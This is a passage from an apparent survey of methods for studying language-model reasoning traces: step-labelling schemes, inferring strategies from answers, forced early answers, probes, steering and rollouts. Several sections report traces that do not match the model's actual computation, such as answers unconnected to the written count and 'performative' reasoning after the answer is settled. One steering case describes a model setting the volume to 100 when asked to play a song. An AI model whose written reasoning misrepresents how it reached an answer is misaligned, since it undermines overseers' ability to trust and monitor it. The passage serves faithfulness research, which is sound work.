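The mix of strategies could change too, because a model that has to report every step may write out each link of a chain that it might otherwise shorten by merging two premises. The models often began by paraphrasing every premise, which may also be a response to the instruction. To measure these effects, researchers could give the same problems to the same models with and without the request and code both sets of responses. The percentages describe how five small models from 2023 wrote when asked for their reasoning, so they are a poor guide to what a current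 model would write unasked.

### Labels for what a step does

Strategy labels such as chain construction suit only a narrow range of problems, and they are hard to apply automatically. Mondorf and Plank trained a classifier on their annotations, but it did badly on new responses. Studies of long traces mostly label each step by its function instead. They concentrate on reasoning models, so their material is closer to an unprompted trace.

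One widely used scheme comes from Alan Schoenfeld's research on mathematics education in the 1980s, which drew on hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud. It divides problem solving into episodes:

- **Read:** restate the question or the given information.
- **Analyze:** recall relevant theory or deduce how things are related.
- **Plan:** announce what to do next.
- **Implement:** carry out the plan, for example by calculating.
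- **Explore:** try out an idea without committing to it.
- **Verify:** judge whether a result or method is right.

A seventh label, "monitor", came later and covers short remarks such as "hold on".

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, applied these labels to DeepSeek-R1's solutions to SAT math questions. A model can plan a calculation as part of checking an answer, so "plan" and "verify" can both fit. They therefore labeled each paragraph by its overall purpose and each sentence by its own function. Trained annotators coded 38 traces containing 3,087 sentences. Given the guidebook and some examples, GPT-4.1 matched the annotators' sentence labels 80.5 percent of the time on a test portion, with a kappa of 0.76. On the full set, it matched only 68 percent of the time.

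*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) extended the scheme with a label for stating the answer and used GPT-5 to label 410,991 sentences from 15 models' solutions to 100 olympiad-level problems. On 7,067 sentences that people also labeled, GPT-5's agreement with them had a kappa of 0.83. Its most common error was to label analysis as implementation, which it did for 16 percent of the sentences people had labeled "analyze". The next table gives the percentage of tokens with each label for some of the models.

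| | Analyze | Implement | Explore | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 | 36 | 9 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 26 | 37 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B, not thinking | 13 | 66 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 23 | 41 | 3 | 5 |
| o3-mini, visible reply only | 32 | 35 | 1 | 5 |

With thinking off, Qwen3-32B seems to have a completely different style of problem solving. Both rows show the same model, so the form of its steps depends heavily on a setting the user may never see. OpenAI's o3-mini, in the last row, reasons at length in a hidden channel, but its visible reply contains almost no exploration. A reader who saw only that reply might conclude that the model had gone straight to the solution.

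The form also varies with the difficulty of the problem, though not always as expected. On 50 grade-school problems from GSM8K, Qwen3-32B with thinking on spent 56 percent of its tokens on verification, about five times its share on the olympiad problems. DeepSeek-R1 spent 8 percent, slightly less than on the olympiad problems. A lot of checking in a trace therefore doesn't reliably indicate a hard question.

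*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) uses a shorter list of four behaviors that depart from working straight through a problem: backtracking (giving up an approach after finding an error), verification, setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working from the goal toward the starting point). For example, in a puzzle whose target is 75, a model that works backward might first look for a number that divides 75. Because the list leaves out ordinary forward steps, it is better suited to studying whether a model searches for a solution than what it does throughout its trace.

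### Seventeen mental processes

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) draws finer distinctions. It divides what could all be called "reflection" into separate labels for actions such as rechecking a sum, finding the cause of a mistake and changing the whole method. Its 17 labels fall into five groups: analysis, inference, judgment, suggestion and reflection. Each paragraph counts as a step and can have more than one label, although 82 percent have only one. The main data are 277,534 steps from DeepSeek-R1's solutions to math problems.

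Chen and colleagues found that on harder problems and in longer traces, DeepSeek-R1 generated more hypotheses, spent more of its steps restating or organizing earlier results, and referred to similar problems less often. In wrong solutions, hypotheses came later, on average 47 percent of the way through the trace, compared with 35 percent in correct ones. They suggest that a model may speculate more after its earlier attempts have failed. The difference in timing also appeared in solutions to programming problems, but not in math solutions by MiniMax-M2, a newer model, so it isn't a general sign of failure.

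The finer labels are less reliable. People coded fewer than 10,000 of the steps, and Gemini 2.5 Flash coded the rest. Its kappa against the human labels was 0.81 when all labels were counted together, but only 0.59 when each category had equal weight, because it did worse on the rare ones. Those include finding the cause of a mistake, one of the distinctions that motivated the scheme. The human annotators, who were the researchers, also started from machine-made labels and corrected them. People tend to accept plausible suggestions, so the agreement is probably higher than it would have been if they had labeled the steps without them.

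The researchers checked four of their main comparisons between correct and incorrect traces against the human labels. All four machine estimates fell within the ranges consistent with the human labels. But those ranges also include zero, so the human labels alone don't establish that correct and incorrect traces differ in these respects.

How a trace is divided into steps also affects the results. When Chen and colleagues cut 100 traces into sentences instead of paragraphs, the number of steps rose from about 112 to 182 per trace. Deduction became more common and organizing information less common, because a long derivation that had counted as one step now counted as several. The share of each kind of step is therefore not directly comparable between studies that cut their traces differently.

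### A "wait" that changes nothing

A functional label may describe how a sentence sounds or what it achieves, and the two can differ greatly, as the word "wait" shows. In the guidebook that Li, Fan and colleagues used, a bare "Wait" counts as monitoring. If the sentence goes on to repeat the question, it counts as reading, and if it suggests another idea, it counts as exploring. Their scheme therefore doesn't treat the word itself as evidence that the model changed its mind.

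The definitions of backtracking vary more. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a report on training a reasoning model, applies the label only to steps that reverse course. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025), which uses the four behaviors as a baseline for its own scheme, also includes returning to an earlier stage to explore an alternative. If a model writes "Wait, maybe I should try factoring," tries it, and then returns to its original method, the broader definition would count this as backtracking, but the narrower one might not. Two studies using different definitions could therefore report very different amounts of backtracking in the same traces.

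Chen, Wu and colleagues compared answers before and after the checks that models often write once they have a result. DeepSeek-R1's checks corrected five wrong answers, whose only errors were in formatting. QwQ's checks corrected none and turned three right answers into wrong ones. Most of the checks repeated the earlier reasoning. A scheme that classifies steps by function would count all of them as verification, although hardly any found a real mistake.

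The researchers then took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off the trace after that answer and used instructions and examples to prompt the model to look for the cause of the mistake, consider alternatives and adjust its method. The model corrected its answer in 43 cases. The prompt may have helped in several ways, including by hinting that the answer was wrong. A fairer test would also use the prompt after right answers and compare it with a plain request to try again.

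### A skipped step

Suppose a response to the marble problem states "if pink, then brown" without mentioning the olive marble. An annotator could call this a compound conclusion from the first two premises or a chain with a missing link, and the text would fit either label. In a longer trace, the missing part may be the hardest part, and readers notice such gaps. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nine experienced users of reasoning models, in which some complained that they couldn't connect premises to conclusions and one mentioned abrupt jumps.

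Their system, ReasonDiag, addresses this by linking each checkable sentence to the earlier sentences it depends on. A language model translates the sentences into formal logic, and a program then tests whether each conclusion follows from its premises. A separate search checks facts. In their example, a trace gives 1992 as the launch year of the Hubble Space Telescope and subtracts it from 2025. The subtraction is the right next step, but Hubble launched in 1990.

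A check like this can locate a gap in the written argument. The coherence score of Şenol and colleagues would miss the gap, because a skipped step need not contradict anything. But the check can't establish how the model got from one written step to the next. The model may have done the missing step within a single run of the network, remembered the result, or guessed.

### A recalled solution that looks like a derivation

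Sometimes a model openly relies on memory in its trace. In one of the solutions that Chen, Wu and colleagues coded, DeepSeek-R1 was counting the ways to fill part of a Sudoku grid. It cited a formula from references it claimed to have found, accepted it for the time being, and eventually gave a wrong answer. Annotators could label this as recalling an analogy because the text mentions the source.

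More often, a recalled solution would show no such sign. A model that has seen a problem and its worked solution many times may reproduce the solution line by line, and annotators would label the lines "analyze" and "implement" as they would in a new derivation. Two annotators could agree on every label, since both read the same words. ChatGPT-3.5's algebra about the bats could have been recalled in this way.

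Ericsson and Simon's subgoal example is less useful for models than for people. A person who names specific, relevant subgoals has probably used them, because such details are hard to invent on the spot. A model that has learned from many worked solutions can supply the details from memory, so they are much weaker evidence that it used the subgoals. Telling recall from derivation requires evidence from outside the trace, such as the model's answers when someone changes the problem so that the remembered solution no longer fits.

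## Checking a supposed strategy against the answers it predicts

A strategy inferred from a model's reasoning trace is a hypothesis about how the model will answer other questions, such as when the cave of bats was a quarter full. Testing the hypothesis requires only questions and answers, so the method works even on models whose reasoning is hidden or that write none.

### Questions on which strategies disagree

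A right answer often fits every candidate strategy. A model that gives 85 for 27 + 58 may have added column by column, added 60 and taken away 2, or remembered the sum. An answer helps to decide between strategies A and B only if one of them makes it more likely than the other does. It multiplies the odds in favor of A by

P(answer given A) / P(answer given B)

If strategy A leads to an answer nine times in ten and strategy B leads to it one time in ten, seeing that answer multiplies the odds in favor of A by nine. All three ways of adding give 85, so seeing 85 doesn't change the odds between them.

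Wrong answers tend to be more informative than correct ones, because different faulty methods go wrong in different ways. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) modeled the rules behind people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles. In about 45 percent of the wrong attempts it modeled, people had picked the wrong attribute. In about 12 percent, they had correctly applied a rule that covered only some of the required steps. At least in people, a wrong answer can reveal a good deal about the procedure that led to it.

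The way errors build up can also tell us about a model's strategy. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a formula for how accuracy falls as a task gets longer, which assumes that a model handles the task in the same way at every length. For adding two long numbers, the formula fitted Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Gemini Pro. The researchers suspected that Pro used different algorithms for different lengths. They then wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the models to split each number into digits and follow a fixed procedure, and the formula fitted all three. This supports their suspicion, but the new prompt also made the models write out every intermediate result, which could itself have changed the errors.

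One failed prediction doesn't rule out a strategy, since a model may use different strategies on different attempts, as Llama 2 seemed to do with the marbles. A fair test needs many attempts or many questions.

### Predicting the next answer from an explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used prediction to measure how informative an explanation is. They had 18 models answer two-way questions, such as whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five predictor models then guessed what each model would say about a similar case with one or two details changed. They guessed once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of avoidable errors that the explanation removed:

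NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the score is the 9-point gain divided by the original 30-point error rate, or 0.3. The actual scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. The researchers reached the same conclusion when the predictors read reasoning traces instead of explanations.

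Depending on the model, about 6 to 15 percent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would not take active measures. That principle predicts the same choice when the men and women change places, but GPT-5.2 then chose to swerve.

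A predictor can also succeed just by working out the correct answer, because models usually give the right answer. To deal with this, Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, chose varied follow-up questions on which the predictor's own answer differed from the model's. They also compared predictors given the reasoning with predictors given only the answer. Then they trained models to write reasoning that made their other answers easier to predict. The training helped by 35 points when the only change to the question was the removal of a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, but by just 2 points on the varied questions. Getting a model to mention a single influence seems much easier than getting it to convey a general way of answering.

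*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no benefit from two Qwen models' ordinary explanations. Training the models to explain themselves produced explanations that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the confident, specific claims in them were often wrong. The researchers suggest that their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different. This is plausible, since a patient profile has only a few features and an explanation only has to name the ones that matter.

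### Puzzles with several right answers

As models improve, they make fewer mistakes that researchers can use to identify their strategies. Puzzles with several correct solutions avoid this problem, because two sound strategies can lead to different solutions.

Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave puzzles with several solutions to 521 people and, a hundred times each, to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They scored the variety of answers from 0 (always the same solution) to 1 (all solutions equally often). People averaged 0.82 as a group and the models 0.29 to 0.48. When asked for one legal move in a Sudoku, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.02. Mirroring a board, which leaves its logic unchanged, shifted the models' choices far more than people's. Going through the board in a fixed direction would have this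 effect, but Wang and colleagues leave identifying the models' strategies to later work.

In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) proposed and tested a specific strategy. In their main puzzles, five entities, E1 to E5, each take a different value from V1 to V5. A list of facts such as "E1 is not in V2" leaves exactly two, four or six solutions. The researchers told the model in the prompt that any solution was acceptable and that it could explain its reasoning but did not have to. They gave 72 puzzles 32 times each to Qwen3-1.7B, Olmo-3.1-32B and gpt-oss-20b, and also tested the larger gpt-oss-120b.

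Each model tended to repeat the same solution to a puzzle. On puzzles with six solutions, a model's most common solution made up 58 to 72 percent of its valid answers, compared with about 26 percent if it had chosen at random. Pairs of the three main models also had the same most common solution on 63 to 81 percent of the puzzles, compared with about 30 percent expected by chance.

To check whether the models gave one solution because they couldn't find the others, Hou and Tang added facts that ruled out every solution but one. In the six-solution puzzles, the solution that comes last in name order made up only 4 to 10 percent of answers without the added facts, but the models found it at least 95 percent of the time when the added facts ruled out the rest. So the models could find the rare solutions, but because the added facts also make a puzzle easier, this doesn't show that the models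 had considered those solutions and passed them over.

### Two searches that end in different places

Hou and Tang's explanation is that the models behave as if they search in a fixed order and report the first complete solution. Such a search fills in one entity at a time, tries that entity's values in the order the puzzle lists them, and backs up when nothing fits. In name order, it starts with E1 and ends with E5. With fewest candidates first, it starts with the entity that has the fewest possible values left. Computer scientists have long used this second order as a rule of thumb, because the most restricted entity is the one most likely to end up with no value that fits.

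A smaller puzzle shows how the two can differ. Ann, Ben and Cal each work one day, Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and no two share a day. Cal can't work on Wednesday, which leaves four valid schedules.

In name order, the search gives Ann Monday and tries Ben on Tuesday. That leaves only Wednesday for Cal, so it backs up, moves Ben to Wednesday and gives Cal Tuesday. With fewest candidates first, it starts with Cal, who has two possible days while the others have three. Cal gets Monday, Ann gets Tuesday and Ben gets Wednesday. Listing the days in reverse changes both results:

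| | Monday listed first | Wednesday listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Name order | Ann Monday, Ben Wednesday, Cal Tuesday | Ann Wednesday, Ben Tuesday, Cal Monday |
| Fewest candidates first | Ann Tuesday, Ben Wednesday, Cal Monday | Ann Wednesday, Ben Monday, Cal Tuesday |

Each of the four valid schedules appears once. Someone who asked a model for a schedule many times, with the days in both orders, could tell which search its answers resembled without reading its reasoning.

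### Predictions made before the answers

A researcher who looks at answers first can nearly always find some procedure that fits them. Hou and Tang formed their hypothesis on the original 72 puzzles and used those results to choose the best of eight candidate procedures for each model. It was a version of fewest candidates first every time. They then drew 48 new puzzles, prepared four versions of each, and recorded what every procedure predicted before the models answered. The two searches disagreed on about 150 of the 192 versions. On those, the percentages of responses that matched each prediction were:

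| | Qwen3-1.7B | Olmo-3.1-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest candidates first | 48 | 48 | 42 |
| Name order | 11 | 12 | 16 |

The lead was 37, 36 and 26 percentage points in these models and 40 points in gpt-oss-120b.

The researchers also changed the puzzles to see whether the answers would change as predicted. They replaced V1 to V5 with arbitrary words, to remove any familiar order, and reversed the order in which the puzzle listed them. The share of answers matching the newly predicted solution rose by 42 to 49 points. Nearly all of this rise came from reversing the list of values. Reversing only the order of each entity's exclusions had an effect of 4 to 7 points. A search would behave like this, because it tries values in their listed order but applies every exclusion regardless of order.

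Asking the models to pick a valid solution at random hardly changed the variety of their answers, but shuffling the value labels and the order of the facts increased it considerably. This also fits the search explanation, since an instruction to be random doesn't change the order of the puzzle. But a model that just had a default answer for each exact prompt would respond similarly, so the successful predictions about which solution would appear are the stronger evidence.

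### What the search rule leaves unexplained

About 40 percent of the responses in the table matched neither search. Hou and Tang also fitted a mixture of all eight procedures and random choice to the answers on the original puzzles. The procedures accounted for 53 percent of the mixture for Qwen3-1.7B, 72 percent for Olmo and 52 percent for gpt-oss-20b, and random choice made up the rest. Name order received no weight for any of the three models. The random share doesn't necessarily mean that the models guess, because it also includes any method that the eight procedures don't cover.

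The tests also don't show whether the models count candidates. Every exclusion removes one value, so the entity with the fewest candidates is always the one the puzzle mentions most often. In the small puzzle, Cal has the fewest possible days and is also the only person with a fact of their own. A model that started with the most-mentioned name would produce the same answers. Adding facts that exclude nothing, such as that Ann isn't working on Thursday or Friday, would separate the two explanations, because Ann would then have the most mentions while Cal still had the fewest possible days.

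Hou and Tang repeated the experiment with logic puzzles in ordinary language, about houses and the people who live in them. Reversing the listed values moved the answers as predicted here too, by 33 to 41 points. But on 41 of the 48 puzzles, three different search procedures led to the same solution, so the answers the models favored there are weak evidence about which procedure the models resemble.

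The written reasoning supports the rule more strongly for some models than for others. The researchers looked for the first assignment each response tried, signaled by words such as "Suppose E4 = V2". This matched the first assignment in the predicted search in 18 of 23 responses from Olmo, but in only 10 of 24 from gpt-oss-20b and 13 of 24 from Qwen3-1.7B. A model can apparently give the answer the rule predicts without showing that search in its reasoning.

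The length of the reasoning is even weaker evidence of the models' strategy. If the models carried out a fewest-candidates-first search in writing, they should write more when that search runs into more dead ends. Olmo and gpt-oss-20b wrote about 2 percent more for each dead end, and Qwen3-1.7B showed no clear increase. Dead ends in the name-order search had no link with length in any model, which slightly favors fewest candidates first. But the two dead-end counts predicted length almost equally well, and most of the link between dead ends and length disappeared when the researchers compared versions of a puzzle that differed only in their labels.

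Hou and Tang stress that their rule "describes outputs, not internal computation." Many processes could favor the same solutions. For example, the network might settle the most restricted entity and then work out the others together, without any search. The researchers also had the models answer without written reasoning, which reduced the share of valid answers by 57 to 86 points and weakened the match with the rule. This does not establish that the search takes place in the text, because the researchers had started each answer with "E1=", which forced the model to begin with E1 whatever order it would otherwise have used.

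### Counting with and without written steps

A model may also use one method when it answers immediately and another when it writes out its reasoning. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) studied this with a task that seems to allow only one strategy. It showed 205 models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked how many there were. The instructions allowed only a number in the reply, so any reasoning in the thinking channel was unprompted. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

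A model that counts by adding one for each item should get equally far whatever the symbols are. One model counted to 89 with commas between the letters but only to 19 with section signs (§) between them, so its method depended on what the row looked like. On rows beyond its counting capacity, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 47 wrong answers, 32 of them exactly 100 too low. It often made the same mistake when it had to give the number in words or as separate digits, so the hundred wasn't lost in writing the final answer. The model may have dropped the hundred earlier, though, in its reasoning before the answer.

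Dai and Fan compared immediate answers with written reasoning in six open-weight models, one of which had no reasoning mode. Reasoning raised the counting capacity of the two gpt-oss models by 64 and 113 percent, left two others unchanged, and lowered Gemma 4 26B's by 40 percent. The gpt-oss models went through the row again in their traces and kept regular subtotals. Gemma counted, expressed doubt about its total, counted again in groups, and kept recounting until it ran out of tokens. Even with four times as many tokens, it still ran out on rows of about 40 items, although it could count to about 80 without reasoning.

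Gemma's immediate answers can't have come from the method in its traces, since it counted higher without writing any groups or subtotals. Someone who read only the traces would learn how Gemma counts in writing but would be wrong about how it counts when it answers immediately. The gains in the gpt-oss models also suggest that writing adds something their silent method lacks. The results for the two unchanged models are harder to interpret, because different methods can have the same limit. Comparing these models' mistakes in the two modes would be more informative than comparing their capacities.

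The effect varies just as much in a larger group. Across 77 models that Dai and Fan tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in capacity was zero, even though reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. Training may be one reason for these differences. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared three successive training stages of one Olmo model on addition. Only the last version was clearly more accurate when it wrote out steps. It gained 6.2 points, but the difference between its gain and the first version's could be due to chance.

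Even when a model writes a count, its answer may come from somewhere else. Dai and Fan read 697 traces that ended in wrong answers, and in 434 of them the final number didn't follow from anything in the text. They also found 80 correct answers to rows longer than the model's usual limit, 30 of them with no actual counting. One model stopped its tally at 93, wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", and was right. Some of these texts were summaries from the provider, which may have left out counting that the model wrote. Still, the answer of 198 is hard to explain unless the model already had an estimate of the total that didn't depend on the tally.

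Dai and Fan attribute the poor results of written counting to the items being identical, so a model that writes "50" cannot mark which item was the fiftieth. Tracking objects that swap places is different because each swap is a separate line that the model can find again. Reasoning raised capacity on that task in 12 of 13 models, typically by a factor of 4.6.

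## Whether the written steps change the answer

In Dai and Fan's counting tests, some answers couldn't have come from the written tally, but few traces contain such an obvious mismatch. When a trace and its answer agree, as in ChatGPT-3.5's reply about the bats, the steps may have led to the answer, or the model may have given the same answer without them.

A model told not to write steps may use a different method, so researchers instead test steps the model has already written. They cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer, have the model continue it many times from the same point, or insert a mistake. These tests measure different things, so a step can matter in one but not in another.

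### Forced early answers

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced both the test that cuts a trace short and the test that adds a mistake. In the paper's illustration, the model has to work out 5!. In its full trace, it writes 5! as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, multiplies this out to 120, and answers 120. When the trace stops after the first line and the model has to answer at once, it gives 50, which suggests that it still needed to write the next line.

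In the main experiment, a chat model with 175 billion parameters answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The prompt asked it to think step by step, so the traces were elicited, and they were short, with four sentences on average. The researchers cut each trace after every sentence and compared the forced answer with the answer after the full trace. They also put mistakes into the traces. These are the results for five of the sets:

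| | Correct without steps (%) | Correct with steps (%) | Effect of cutting | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Easy (grade-school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The last two columns give roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over every point where the researchers cut the trace or added a mistake. On the two science sets, more than 90 percent of the model's answers were the same with no steps as with the full trace. On AQuA, the trace changed more than 60 percent of the answers.

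Written steps that change a model's answers don't necessarily improve them. On LogiQA, the steps changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so the model must have lost nearly as many correct answers as it gained. Comparing benchmark scores with and without steps therefore can't show how much a model's answers depend on the steps.

How much the answer depended on the written steps also varied with the size of the model. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing steps more often than the largest model did. On addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, steps changed the answer less often in larger models and on easier sums. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the steps make less difference to a more capable model because it can often predict the answer confidently without them.

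If an answer forced partway through the reasoning matches the final one, the model could have stopped there and given the same answer. A mismatch is harder to interpret. On AQuA, forced answers rarely matched until the last two sentences, but the model nearly always stated its answer near the end, so cutting those sentences removes the stated answer along with any calculation. The model also has to answer at a point where it would normally have kept writing, and a bad guess there may be poor evidence of which answer the reasoning was leading to.

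### From 4 percent to 99 percent

Later studies that forced early answers seem to contradict each other. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solve 200 GSM8K problems and asked for an answer after each step. The model was right on 1.5 percent of the problems before it had written anything, 2 percent after one step, 14 percent after two, 27 percent after three and 56 percent with its full solution. Results for a 7-billion-parameter model were almost the same. These problems need several operations in a row, and models of this size evidently can't do them all in a single pass.

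Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, report nearly the opposite. They forced an answer after every sentence of traces from several reasoning models. For Qwen3-4B, the forced answer changed on only 32 percent of questions, and after the last change the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. Their title sums up the conclusion they drew. But the average covers four very different kinds of task:

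| Qwen3-4B | Forced answer never changed | Share of the trace after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which tool to use | 99% | 57% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67% | 43% |
| Writing a search query | 63% | 45% |
| Math problems with a numerical answer | 24% | 52% |

(These figures ignore changes that lasted only a few sentences. On multiple-choice and math problems, forced answers often switched and then switched back.)

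The forced answer changed about three times out of four on math problems, but almost never on tool choice. The math result agrees with Garcia's finding that small models need to write out the steps. Whether language models appear to decide early therefore depends mostly on the type of question.

The last column is weaker evidence of early decisions than it seems. If a trace contained exactly one change, at a random point, half the trace would follow it on average, so shares of 43 to 57 percent are about what we would expect without any tendency to decide early. The many traces in which the answer never changed are much better evidence.

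The later text may also have been useful for checking an answer, even when the check confirmed it. Datta and colleagues tested how often it helped. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal activity, to detect when the answer had settled, and stopped the trace there. This shortened the trace by about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percent. The later text therefore corrected some answers, but rarely.

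### Comparing the text with the network's activity

A forced answer can reveal that a model already has an answer, but someone reading the trace may not be able to tell. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured this gap in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. At many points in each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the network's activity over the whole trace so far, and they forced the model to answer. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and name the answer the trace had settled on, or decline if there was none.

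The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam, and mostly require recall. On these, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the beginning, long before the reader could. The harder questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a difficult subset of the GPQA science questions. On these, all three methods started near chance accuracy and improved as the trace went on.

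To compare the methods, the researchers measured how differently the accuracy of two of them rose as the trace went on. A score of 0 means that both rose at the same rate:

| | Probe and reader | Forced answer and reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall questions | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, recall questions | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, hard science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

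In DeepSeek-R1 the gap nearly vanished on hard science questions, while in gpt-oss it shrank by about half. Accuracy on recall questions started near the top and had little room to rise, so the high scores there mostly reflect how much the models could answer at the start. Smaller models could answer less at the start. In the smallest distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe began near chance even on the recall questions.

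Boppana and colleagues call a trace performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose the meaning of "New World Order" from four options. The probe gave the eventual answer a probability of more than 90 percent before the first step. The model still began by writing that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's reading barely changed.

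"Performative" suggests an audience and a pretense, and the experiment doesn't show either. The reader had to wait until the trace settled on an answer, so a model that has learned to go through every option before naming one will produce a gap however it reached the answer. Training that rewards only the final answer gives a model no incentive to state it early. The gap does show that on recall questions, someone reading the trace will often think the matter is open when the rest of the text is very unlikely to change the answer. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95 percent saved 68 percent of the tokens on these questions and kept 97 percent of the accuracy.

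### Whether changes of direction are real

If much of a trace has no effect on the answer, the sentences in which the model seems to change its mind might have none either. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label every paragraph in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization on the recall questions. There were 2.0 such paragraphs per hundred in the 215 of 522 traces where the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or more throughout, and 4.5 per hundred in the other traces.

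The researchers conclude that changes of direction usually reflect real uncertainty. In their summary they go further, writing that these changes occur "almost exclusively" where confidence shifts, which is hard to reconcile with a rate that only doubles. The two groups of traces also come from different questions. Harder questions probably produce both more doubt in the network and more doubt expressed in the text, so the comparison can't show that a particular "wait" marks a particular shift in confidence.

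The researchers looked for that closer link and didn't find a consistent one. On recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten paragraphs after a large shift in the probe's reading as at other times, but this was not true on hard science questions. gpt-oss tended to reconsider before the shifts. The results also depended on how large a shift the researchers required and how many paragraphs they searched.

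In individual traces, the text and the probe's reading can still match closely. DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a print command without parentheses would output in Python 3. It first favored the answer that is right for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90 percent as the model went through the options. At the 38th paragraph, the model turned to the difference between the two versions, and the text and the probe's reading changed together. A confident reading early in a trace is therefore a prediction that later steps can change.

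### Decisions before the first word

A model's activity may predict its choice even before the trace begins. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied the choice between calling an outside tool, such as a search function, and replying without one. They trained simple probes on the activity of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before the first reasoning token. Given one case where the model went on to use a tool and one where it didn't, the probe scored the tool case higher more than 90 percent of the time, for both models and on both benchmarks.

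A decision can be predictable before the model has made it. Whether a tool is needed often follows from the request and the list of tools, and the network has processed both before it writes anything. A person could also predict many of these choices from the prompt.

The researchers therefore intervened on the activity. They averaged it over cases where the model used a tool, did the same for cases where it didn't, and took the difference

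v = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average for tool use and μ₋ the average for no tool. Then they added a multiple of v to the network's activity to push it toward using a tool, or subtracted it to push the other way. At the strongest setting, this reversed 11 to 79 percent of choices when the models were thinking, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. A similar vector from an unrelated task reversed none.

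In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music. With the push toward tool use, the model noted the mismatch in its trace, supposed that the user might have meant the volume function, and set the volume to 100. The model often argued for the reversed choice in this way, and its trace usually grew longer.

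The intervention shows that this feature of the network's activity affects the choice. It is weaker evidence that the model chose before reasoning, because the researchers kept intervening while the model wrote, and this could have changed the choice by changing the written steps. Intervening only before the first token, then letting the model write freely, would distinguish these possibilities.

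### Sampling the rest of the trace again

A forced answer shows what a model would say if it stopped reasoning at a given point. To learn what it would say if it continued, researchers have it finish the trace many times from that point. These continuations, called rollouts, differ because software picks each token partly at random. The share of rollouts that reach a particular answer estimates how likely the model is to reach it from that point.

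*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the written steps can change the answer. A 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began with the plausible shortcut that each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so five of them should give 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

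Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of rollouts that ended in 19 fell steadily. In sentence 13, the model set out to convert the number to an ordinary decimal first, and the share rose sharply. From there the calculation runs:

66666 in base 16 = 419,430

⌊log₂(419,430)⌋ + 1 = 18 + 1 = 19

When the model had to answer right after sentence 13, it still got the problem wrong, because it had only said it would do the conversion. The sentence mattered because of the steps it led to, so forcing an answer at that point did not reveal its importance at all.

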